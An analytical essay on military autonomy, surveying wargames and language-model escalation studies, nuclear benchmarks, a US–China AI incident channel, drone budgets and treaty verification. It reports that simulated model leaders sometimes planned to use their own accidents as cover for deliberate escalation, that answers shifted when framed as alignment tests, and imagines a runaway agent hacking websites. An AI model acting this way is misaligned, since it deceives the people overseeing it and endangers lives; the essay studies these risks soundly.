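Even a very reliable weapon will eventually make a mistake if it has enough opportunities. Suppose that two countries' forces meet at sea or in the air 200 times a year, and that an automated system wrongly attacks in 0.1 per cent of those encounters. The chance of a year without a wrongful attack is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one. The table shows how much a human check would help. All of these figures are invented.

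| Errors a human stops | Chance of at least one wrongful attack in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 86% |
| 30% | 13% | 75% |
| 90% | 2% | 18% |

A poor human check makes very little difference, and more encounters can cancel out even the large benefit of a good one. If cheap drones raised the number of encounters from 200 to 2,000 a year, a human who stopped 90 per cent of the errors would only bring the yearly chance of one getting through back to 18 per cent. The two halves of Lin-Greenberg's argument could therefore work against each other, because drones could make each incident less dangerous but incidents much more frequent.

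The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for software because a hundred boats running the same program will all misread the same unusual radar signal. A faulty update might cause no wrongful attacks for years and then four in one night, and the other side would be unlikely to believe those were accidental.

How many of an AI's errors a person would stop depends partly on how much they trust it. To study automation bias, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants could revise their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers varied how they described the adviser's competence. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely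 to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot.

The finding is a concern for armies because a short course on a new system could make cautious officers overconfident. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake. Trained officers may do better, or they may do worse when tired and under fire. The experiment measured how readily people changed their answers in one kind of task, so it does not provide a figure for the table.

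Operators have sometimes failed to catch a machine's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew fired on it. Because these were allied aircraft, the deaths led to inquiries rather than retaliation. If the Tornado had belonged to a country close to war with the United States, its government might have retaliated before an inquiry was complete.

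### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, examined several of these dangers through a wargame about a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, using it as a kind of threat.

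Switching a fleet's guns from manual to automatic is a poor way to send a signal. An opponent can see the fleet leave port, but it can't see that change. If the commander announces it, the opponent may not believe it. If the opponent does believe it, the threat works only because nobody can be sure of stopping the guns, which also makes an accident more likely.

The RAND game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also suggested that allies might not see replacing crewed systems as a weaker commitment to defend them, which would make the signalling problem less serious than theory implies. Wong and her colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. They called their report exploratory. Its single game shows that players can stumble into escalation this way, but not how often real commanders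 would, or whether a similar game without autonomous systems would have gone better.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes another game, in which a team playing China faced two versions of the American National Security Council, one made up of people and one run by AI. The AI council signalled a preference for keeping confrontation to a minimum, while the human council seemed readier to act aggressively. The China team backed down against the human council, but when it faced the AI council it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands close to the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion.

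So a cautious machine could make war more likely if its opponent mistakes caution for weakness. But Americans played the Chinese side, and the institute warns that they may have projected their own way of thinking onto China. Two human councils with different temperaments might also have produced the same contrast, since the China team could have been responding to how conciliatory the council was rather than to its being run by software.

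Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared people and language models more systematically by giving the same fictional US–China crisis over Taiwan to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to language models. The American side had a new autonomous weapon, and teams first advised whether to let it fire automatically, use it only to find targets, or hold fire. They then learned that the president had chosen fully automatic fire and that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese personnel. Teams recommended a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to invasion. The researchers varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction.

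Overall, the models' choices were fairly close to the experts', but they could be more aggressive and shifted with changes to the scenario. When a model simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed far too easily. Telling the model that the advisers were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its decisions. That is a serious fault in a tool for preparing for a crisis, because the personalities of the people in the room are a large part of what a leader needs to understand. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

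### Language models as national leaders

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known early experiment, which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Each of five language models controlled eight agents representing imaginary countries in simulations covering 14 days. The simulations began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the agents chose from 27 actions, including negotiation, attack and the use of nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict when. The models also built up their arms, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

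These results are out of date. Companies have replaced the models several times, and the 2025 paper reports that two simple changes by the user greatly reduced escalation in the same game. The results are still a useful warning that a model can avoid escalating for several turns and then take an extreme step.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave newer models a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

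At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

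The rules of the game explain some of this. When the two sides' actions were revealed, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made concessions therefore gave up territory. The leaders' profiles and the scenarios also encouraged escalation, since one leader had a high tolerance for risk and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Human players who wanted to win might also have used nuclear weapons often. Payne had no human players for comparison, so the 95 per cent figure is not evidence that models are more warlike than people.

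Differences between the models are more informative because they all played under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. With deadlines, its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne concludes that developers who test a model's restraint in one kind of situation may learn little about its restraint in another. He admits that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's story.

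Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating one to three steps beyond what the player had chosen, and only that player learned that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 caused all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide but limited nuclear campaign in the other. A leader who chooses the second-highest level of escalation, expecting to stop there, leaves no room for error. This risk comes more from the chance of accidents than from how language models behave, and it applies to human leaders too.

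The largest newer study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 situations written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation. They recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model, and this was nearly always a threat.

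GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. In Payne's tournament, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games, counting both sides of the one it played against itself. In the benchmark, it hardly ever recommended nuclear use, and neither did any other model. A tournament game gives a model up to 40 chances to use nuclear weapons, while a benchmark question gives it only one. The benchmark also had no opponent, no score and no memory of earlier insults. Because the results mostly reflect these differences in test design, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war.

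Jensen and colleagues' most worrying result for an army is how unstable the models' answers were. When a model was asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions on escalation. For 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious, though, because the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

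The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, as the models often cited a country's own doctrine. But if an American officer used such a model to predict what North Korea would do, the prediction could reflect how the English-language texts in the model's training data portray the country rather than how it would act.

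### What simulated leaders can show

Games are good at revealing possibilities that planners have overlooked. The RAND game, for example, showed that players may use autonomy settings as threats, a lesson that doesn't depend on a large sample. Games can also isolate a cause if researchers change one thing and assign players at random. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of such games from early 2023, which varied how much players knew about the extent of a rival's AI adoption. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security.

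Wargames can't measure the probability of a war. Players know that nobody will die and often want to see what happens next, whereas real leaders are afraid and have families, rivals at home and generals who may not obey. When a language model escalates in a simulation, nobody can be sure why. It may be following the rules of the game, imitating Cold War literature or expressing some tendency from its training. League and Dawson (2026) asked this question in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and answered "We Don't Know". A model's answers about war may also change when the question is part of a safety test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

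These doubts apply less to a narrower use of the results. An army that plans to give its staff a particular model can put its own questions to that model hundreds of times, with and without a deadline, and reject it if the answers swing between diplomacy and nuclear threats. Such a test can show that a model is unfit to advise, but not that it is safe in a real crisis, where the questions will be new.

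No government is proposing to let a language model command its nuclear forces, and Payne says no researchers are either. The games with human players are closer to decisions that states may delegate, such as whether a boat returns fire. But these games are fewer and smaller, so there is less evidence about the more realistic danger.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after messages in the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. A hotline depends on people, so it is too slow to prevent a first automated exchange of fire between A's and B's boats, but it can help prevent a second if the weapons stop long enough for someone to call. To allow time for that call, a state could program its systems to defend themselves once and then hold fire until a person approved more, much as the futures exchange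 paused trading in 2010. The state would risk losing some boats in a real attack, but that risk is easier to accept when the boats have no crews.

A hotline also helps only if governments use it. When an Indian missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022, the two armies already had a direct line, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to warn them. India explained the accident publicly two days later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments sometimes refuse to talk to show anger, and better equipment won't change that.

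Rules that work without a conversation are a useful supplement. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet warships to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulated attacks. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review the incidents that still happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, a forum for states to share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

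A rule on distance would be the easiest part to apply. Each side can measure distance by radar, nobody has to reveal any code, and software can keep to a fixed limit more reliably than an ambitious captain. The rule would also reduce encounters. In the invented example, halving them from 200 to 100 a year would cut the yearly chance of a wrongful attack from 18 to about 10 per cent. The difficulty is political, because ships often come close to each other when their governments disagree about whose waters they are in, and a government may fear that keeping its distance would look like giving up its claim.

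In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states could mark autonomous systems so that others could recognise them. A light or radio signal identifying a boat as uncrewed would help an opponent avoid reading human intent into a strange manoeuvre. But the opponent would also know that they could seize or sink the boat without killing anyone. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. That incident ended reasonably well, but a navy that lost a drone every week might start to defend them. A mark showing whether a weapon was in automatic mode would be more useful but much harder to trust, because the crew could change the mode without changing the mark.

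### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the two leaders agreed to call "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

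Infocom notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at a gala in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was under way but the two countries were still establishing the channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

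Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with civilian software that had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

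Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without domestic reporting, a government might learn about its own company's runaway agent from the foreign ministry of the country the agent had attacked. Setting the threshold takes judgment, because one that is too low will fill the channel with trivial break-ins until the staff stop paying attention, while one that is too high will delay the first message until the other side's generals are already meeting.

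The channel would help most when neither government intended harm and one knows more than the other, as with the severed power line. It would help less with armed drones. Nothing in the announcement shows that the channel covers military systems, and the two governments would probably discuss an automatic exchange of fire through military contacts. China suspended several such contacts after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that the two countries' present relationship allowed.

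Even a prompt message may not be believed, because a government that has attacked on purpose can also claim that its software malfunctioned. In Payne's games, the models sometimes produced plans to use their own accidents as cover for deliberate escalation. The receiving government will want more than an apology, and could ask the sender to shut down the system involved, pull back similar ones where satellites can see them, or hand over part of the records. The 1983 Soviet false alarm was easier to handle in this respect, because the officer on duty only had to persuade his own side.

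## Are states racing to field autonomous weapons, and could agreed limits hold?

States are racing to build drones. It is harder to tell whether they are also racing to build autonomous weapons, because governments publish figures for drones but almost never for those that can attack without human approval. Limits on autonomy could hold between rivals if both distrust the technology and have a fair chance of catching each other cheating. Some of that distrust exists, but most methods for detecting cheating are still proposals.

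### What counts as an arms race

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in 1958 as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions. Under this definition, each side has to be reacting to the other, and not just to a war elsewhere or a fall in prices. In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray proposed a looser definition, which doesn't require peacetime and counts rapid improvement in weapons as well as growth in their number. Because Russia and Ukraine are at war, they can be in an arms race only under Gray's definition.

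### The American build-up

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of drones within two years, each cheap enough to lose. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people, so it had the competitive motive that Huntington's definition requires. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and that the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* had revealed a series of test failures.

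The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then absorbed Replicator. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of this request:

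- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land and at sea;
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones;
- $13.5 billion for logistics;
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", mainly software that lets uncrewed systems work together;
- $4.3 billion for personnel, training and related support.

Only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion, about 8 per cent, is specifically for autonomy. That figure leaves out some spending on autonomous weapons, because some of the drones the Pentagon buys may be able to choose targets, and some of its drone defences will fire automatically. But the full $53.6 billion is too broad a measure, because it also covers shipping containers and remotely piloted aircraft.

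The 240-fold increase is misleading too. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*) that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" under one office for the first time, so part of the increase comes from moving existing work. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money.

The group probably won't get most of the money requested for it. Only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In early December that route appeared closed, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Senate appropriators have offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems through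 the regular budget, including an additional $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That $3 billion is a small fraction of the request but 13 times what the group received in fiscal 2026.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to scale up autonomous and robotic systems. This is probably the same money as the department's $53.6 billion request, which its overview shows is also a reconciliation request. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) treats the two as separate, but adding them together would probably count the same money twice.

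Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if Congress refused its funding request, the Pentagon would consider giving up some costlier conventional weapons to keep paying for drones and autonomous systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. If it did, that would be better evidence of its priorities than a request that Congress was unlikely to grant in full.

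### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to create it, on 30 September 2026. Vincent reports that the project's leaders plan to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January, and that their 30 November memo describes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons, which remotely piloted drones can also do.

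The president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the law firm article in the National Law Review. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not put the command into this year's defence act. In that case, according to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

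The army's plans come closer to the weapons discussed in Geneva. In October its acting secretary ordered it to field a group of systems faster, by fiscal 2028, including "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems. It is unclear from the phrase "autonomous fires" whether a person will approve each shot. Most of the army's published numbers are for drones in general. It plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each.

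### China, Russia and Ukraine

China publishes no budget for autonomous weapons. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is fast but steady, without the sudden jump one would expect in a classic arms race. The best outside estimate of its military AI spending dates back to 2021. *Harnessed Lightning*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated from published purchasing records that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. This figure covers all military AI, including maintenance software, but leaves out secret contracts.

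In September 2025 China paraded large uncrewed submarines and drones designed to fly alongside fighter aircraft. The parade did not show how much these systems could do without an operator.

President Trump claims that Chinese military spending exceeds $4 trillion including subsidies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*. That would be about a fifth of China's annual GDP. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's military spending at $314 billion for 2024. A government that exaggerates its rival's spending may still race to match the exaggerated figure, but such claims are poor evidence of what the rival is doing.

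Russia and Ukraine produce drones in far greater numbers, and each has created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, Ukraine in 2024 and Russia in 2025. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025, and the Kyiv Independent's *Taking lessons from Ukraine war, Trump's US defense budget prioritizes drones, missiles* reports a plan for 30,000 long-range ones.

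In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI kits that guide drones in the last stage of flight. That is enough for less than 1 per cent of the small drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, and drones with these kits are still only semi-autonomous.

| | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $53.6 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | All drones, counter-drone defences, logistics and training |
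| United States | $4.5 billion of that request | Software and testing for uncrewed systems that work together |
| United States | 340,000 small drones over two years | All small drones in the programme |
| China | More than $1.6 billion a year, estimated in 2021 | All military AI in published contracts |
| Russia | More than 1.5 million made in 2024 | All drones, by the government's own count |
| Ukraine | About 4.5 million planned for 2025 | All small drones steered by video |
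| Ukraine | 30,000 planned for 2025 | All long-range drones |
| Ukraine | 33,000 guidance kits ordered in 2025 | Semi-autonomous drones |

Russia and Ukraine are in a drone race by Gray's definition, since each improves its drones in response to the other. Jamming, for example, led to drones that guide themselves in the last stage of flight and to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The United States is trying to build up very quickly and names China as a reason, but most of the comparable information about China is missing. None of these figures shows how many autonomous weapons any country has.

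### The sceptics' case

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the first American directive on autonomous weapons, rejected the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military spending on AI was far too small to fit the classic definition of an arms race. He cited an estimate of about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget. He also argued that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a battleship, so an army that adopts it for paperwork and maintenance is not necessarily in an arms race.

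The fiscal 2027 request weakens his point about scale, because it includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 3 per cent of the whole defence request. But this money also depends on reconciliation, and most of it would pay for computing that could serve intelligence and supply staff as well as weapons.

Cost also explains much of the American build-up. Fox News' *Army pushes battlefield AI as counter-drone fight takes center stage* quotes General Randy George, then the army's chief of staff, as saying that a $5,000 drone calls for an interceptor costing $2,000 to $4,000. An army would want cheaper interceptors even if no rival were developing autonomous weapons. The Iran war has added another motive. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the record budget is partly meant to refill depleted stocks.

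Scharre still warned that competition could lead countries to cut testing short so they can field AI before their rivals, however much they spend. There is some evidence of this pressure in Washington, where Hegseth told officials at an army conference in October, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." He was speaking about barriers to new technology in general and didn't single out safety tests. Even so, the public record supports Scharre's worry about haste better than it supports the idea that two countries are stockpiling autonomous weapons.

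### When delegating always pays

A simple game shows why two governments might both delegate attacks to machines even though each would prefer that neither did. Each government can either delegate or restrain itself by keeping a person able to approve or stop attacks. The payoffs are invented numbers that measure how good each result is for a government, with Country A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
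|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by delegating, because delegating lets its weapons react faster and keep working when B jams their links. If B delegates, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by delegating. So A does better by delegating, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both delegate and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained.

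More trust would not help here, because A would gain by delegating even if it were certain that B would hold back. A treaty would have to change the incentives, for example by making cheating likely to provoke a response that leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

### When the weapons are unreliable

Suppose instead that autonomous weapons often hit the wrong target or fail when the enemy deceives them. Delegating alone might then pay 2.5 instead of 4, because friendly fire and dead civilians use up much of the advantage. The other payoffs stay the same:

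| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A delegates** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains:

- restraining pays 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*;
- delegating pays 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + 0.5*p*.

If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint has the higher expected payoff when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, and so is mutual delegation. A government that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will therefore delegate, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

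Governments can also reduce the harm of restraining alone, so that they need less confidence that a rival will do the same. If A has cable-guided drones that resist jamming and automatic guns that defend its ships, its payoff from restraining alone might be 1.5 instead of 1. A would then restrain if it thought B was more likely than not to do the same. This is an argument for leaving defensive systems out of a ban.

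Both games leave a lot out. A real government can delegate some attacks and not others, and it has more than one rival. A government that believes the Russian and American argument that these weapons can spare civilians might also prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint, and it would then have no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

### Which game do officials describe?

American officials often warn that an adversary may force them to give machines more authority. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, for instance, acknowledges that adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. In 2025 Dan Driscoll, then the army secretary, called a drone swarm a "nearly impossible idea" for humans to handle and said defences had to be automated. He was referring to defence against machines, which American policy already treats more leniently.

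Officials could give these warnings whether they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games a government does better by delegating if its rival delegates. If the rival held back, a government would still delegate in the prisoner's dilemma but would hold back in the stag hunt.

In 2016 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary under President Obama, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except where events moved faster than people could react, but might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so. This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt, who prefers to cooperate as long as others do. The tests for unintended attacks in the Pentagon's directive also rest on the assumption that an unreliable weapon can hurt its own side.

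Some more recent statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better. Trump said in December that with the full defence budget, "Nobody will be even close to competing with us." A leader who wants such a lead has little reason to hold back, even if China does. But Trump was talking about the whole budget, so his remark does not show what he would do about unsupervised weapons.

Chinese writing on the subject is just as mixed. The party's distrust of weapons that might not obey fits the stag hunt, while some military authors' forecasts that combat will become too fast for people fit the prisoner's dilemma. The officials on each side who worry about losing control are the most likely to accept limits. They may lose the argument as the weapons become more reliable, because the payoff from being the only side to delegate would then rise from 2.5 towards 4.

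### Could inspectors tell?

In a stag hunt, verification helps by making each side more confident that the other will restrain. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B restrains, and inspectors then examine B's drones. If every honest country passes the inspection and 40 per cent of cheats pass too, a pass raises A's estimate to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent, which is enough for A to restrain. If 80 per cent of cheats pass, the estimate rises only to about 56 per cent, and A delegates. With these numbers, inspectors have to catch more than half of the cheats for a pass to persuade A to restrain.

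It would be hard to do that by inspecting today's drones. B could show inspectors a fleet that waits for approval, then change the software after they left. Even inspectors allowed to read all the code could vouch only for the version they had read.

Watching drones in use also reveals little about whether a person approves each attack. A drone that pauses for a second before diving may be waiting for an operator or processing an image. If an operator approves the attack by radio, an enemy may detect the signal, but an encrypted approval can look the same as a routine position report. Missile inspectors have an easier job because they can count silos, and a country can't build new ones quickly.

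Verification can also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the two countries play it every year and respond to cheating. Suppose that each values a payoff next year at 80 per cent of the same payoff now. A country that cheats for a year gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If the other side catches it and both delegate from then on, it gets 1 less in every later year. Valued today, those losses are 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which add up to 4. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off on average if the chance of being caught exceeds 25 per cent.

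So verification does not have to be nearly perfect. But the calculation assumes no false accusations, and a jammed drone that hits the wrong vehicle could easily look like a violation. It also assumes that governments care about the long run. A government that expects a war soon would care much less about what happens afterward, so deterring it would take a far higher risk of detection.

### Logs, tests and visible limits

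Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human approval in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. They would give an international body a "hash" of the record, a short code calculated from it. The code doesn't reveal the record's contents, but almost any change to the record would change the code. If an attack later looked suspicious, the state could hand over that one record, and investigators could use the code to check that nobody had altered the record since.

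The plan would protect most military secrets and make it hard to invent an approval afterwards. It would not prove that the original record was accurate, since software could log a click that no person made. A state could also fail to file a record, though an attack with no matching code would be evidence of cheating. The plan would work best if the weapon's hardware created the record and inspectors could examine that hardware, but even then it would not show whether the operator had thought about the target.

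States could also disclose how they test their weapons. They already do something similar with hardware under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures that includes demonstrations of new types of major weapons. If the example drone ignored buses and stopped on command in a demonstration, a rival would have some evidence that its owners were serious about controlling it. However, the rival would also learn how to deceive the drone, and the demonstration would not show how later software would behave. Disclosing the test procedure without the results would reveal less, but it would also be less reassuring.

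Limits on what a weapon attacks, and on where and for how long, are easier to check, because the hardware constrains some of them. If a weapon's only sensor detects radar signals, no software update will enable it to target ordinary lorries. A rule allowing unsupervised attacks only by weapons with sensors this limited would therefore be fairly easy to verify. It would also be strict, because it would exclude weapons with ordinary cameras, which can be used to find almost any target.

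A battery limits search time more loosely. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its battery lasts an hour. It would have 30 minutes left to search an area 50 kilometres away, or 54 minutes if the area were 10 kilometres away. A treaty could cap the battery and leave the exact search time to a software timer. Inspectors would then know the maximum search time, but not whether the timer worked.

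Limits on where autonomous weapons may attack are the hardest to check in advance but the easiest to check afterwards. If states declared the zones in which their drones might attack without supervision, they could be asked to explain wreckage found far outside them. An army could blame jamming or accuse the enemy of moving the wreckage, and sometimes it would be right, but repeated strikes outside the zones would be harder to excuse. Violations of a ban on targeting people would also be harder to excuse if they were repeated, because one death may be an accident but a long series of similar attacks suggests a target profile that includes people.

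These limits would leave many autonomous weapons legal and would not guarantee that a person approved each attack, so campaigners may reasonably think them too weak. But a modest rule that a rival can partly check may restrain an army more than a broad promise of human control that nobody can check.

### What blinding lasers and landmines suggest

China has cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. The ban forbids using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to others. It doesn't provide for inspections, but no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon.

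The ban on blinding lasers probably held because armies gave up little. They could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, and they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. In the terms of the games, a state that broke the ban alone would have gained little. Autonomous drones are a harder case because an army limited to remotely controlled drones may lose them whenever the enemy jams the radio. The laser ban is encouraging only for limits on weapons that armies do not much want, such as those with all five of the traits China lists.

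Landmines were already in wide use when states restricted them. The 1997 treaty requires its members to destroy their stocks of anti-personnel mines within four years and to report every year on what they have left. Members have destroyed more than 55 million, and they could prove it because mines can be counted and blown up in front of witnesses. Deleting an autonomous weapon's targeting software would be harder to verify, because the government could keep a copy.

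The treaty also changed the behaviour of some states outside it, and the open trade in these mines nearly stopped. War has since strained the treaty. Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2025 Ukraine declared it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states withdrew under the treaty's rules, which require six months' notice, so their neighbours had warning. But an army could drop a limit on its drones' software without telling anyone.

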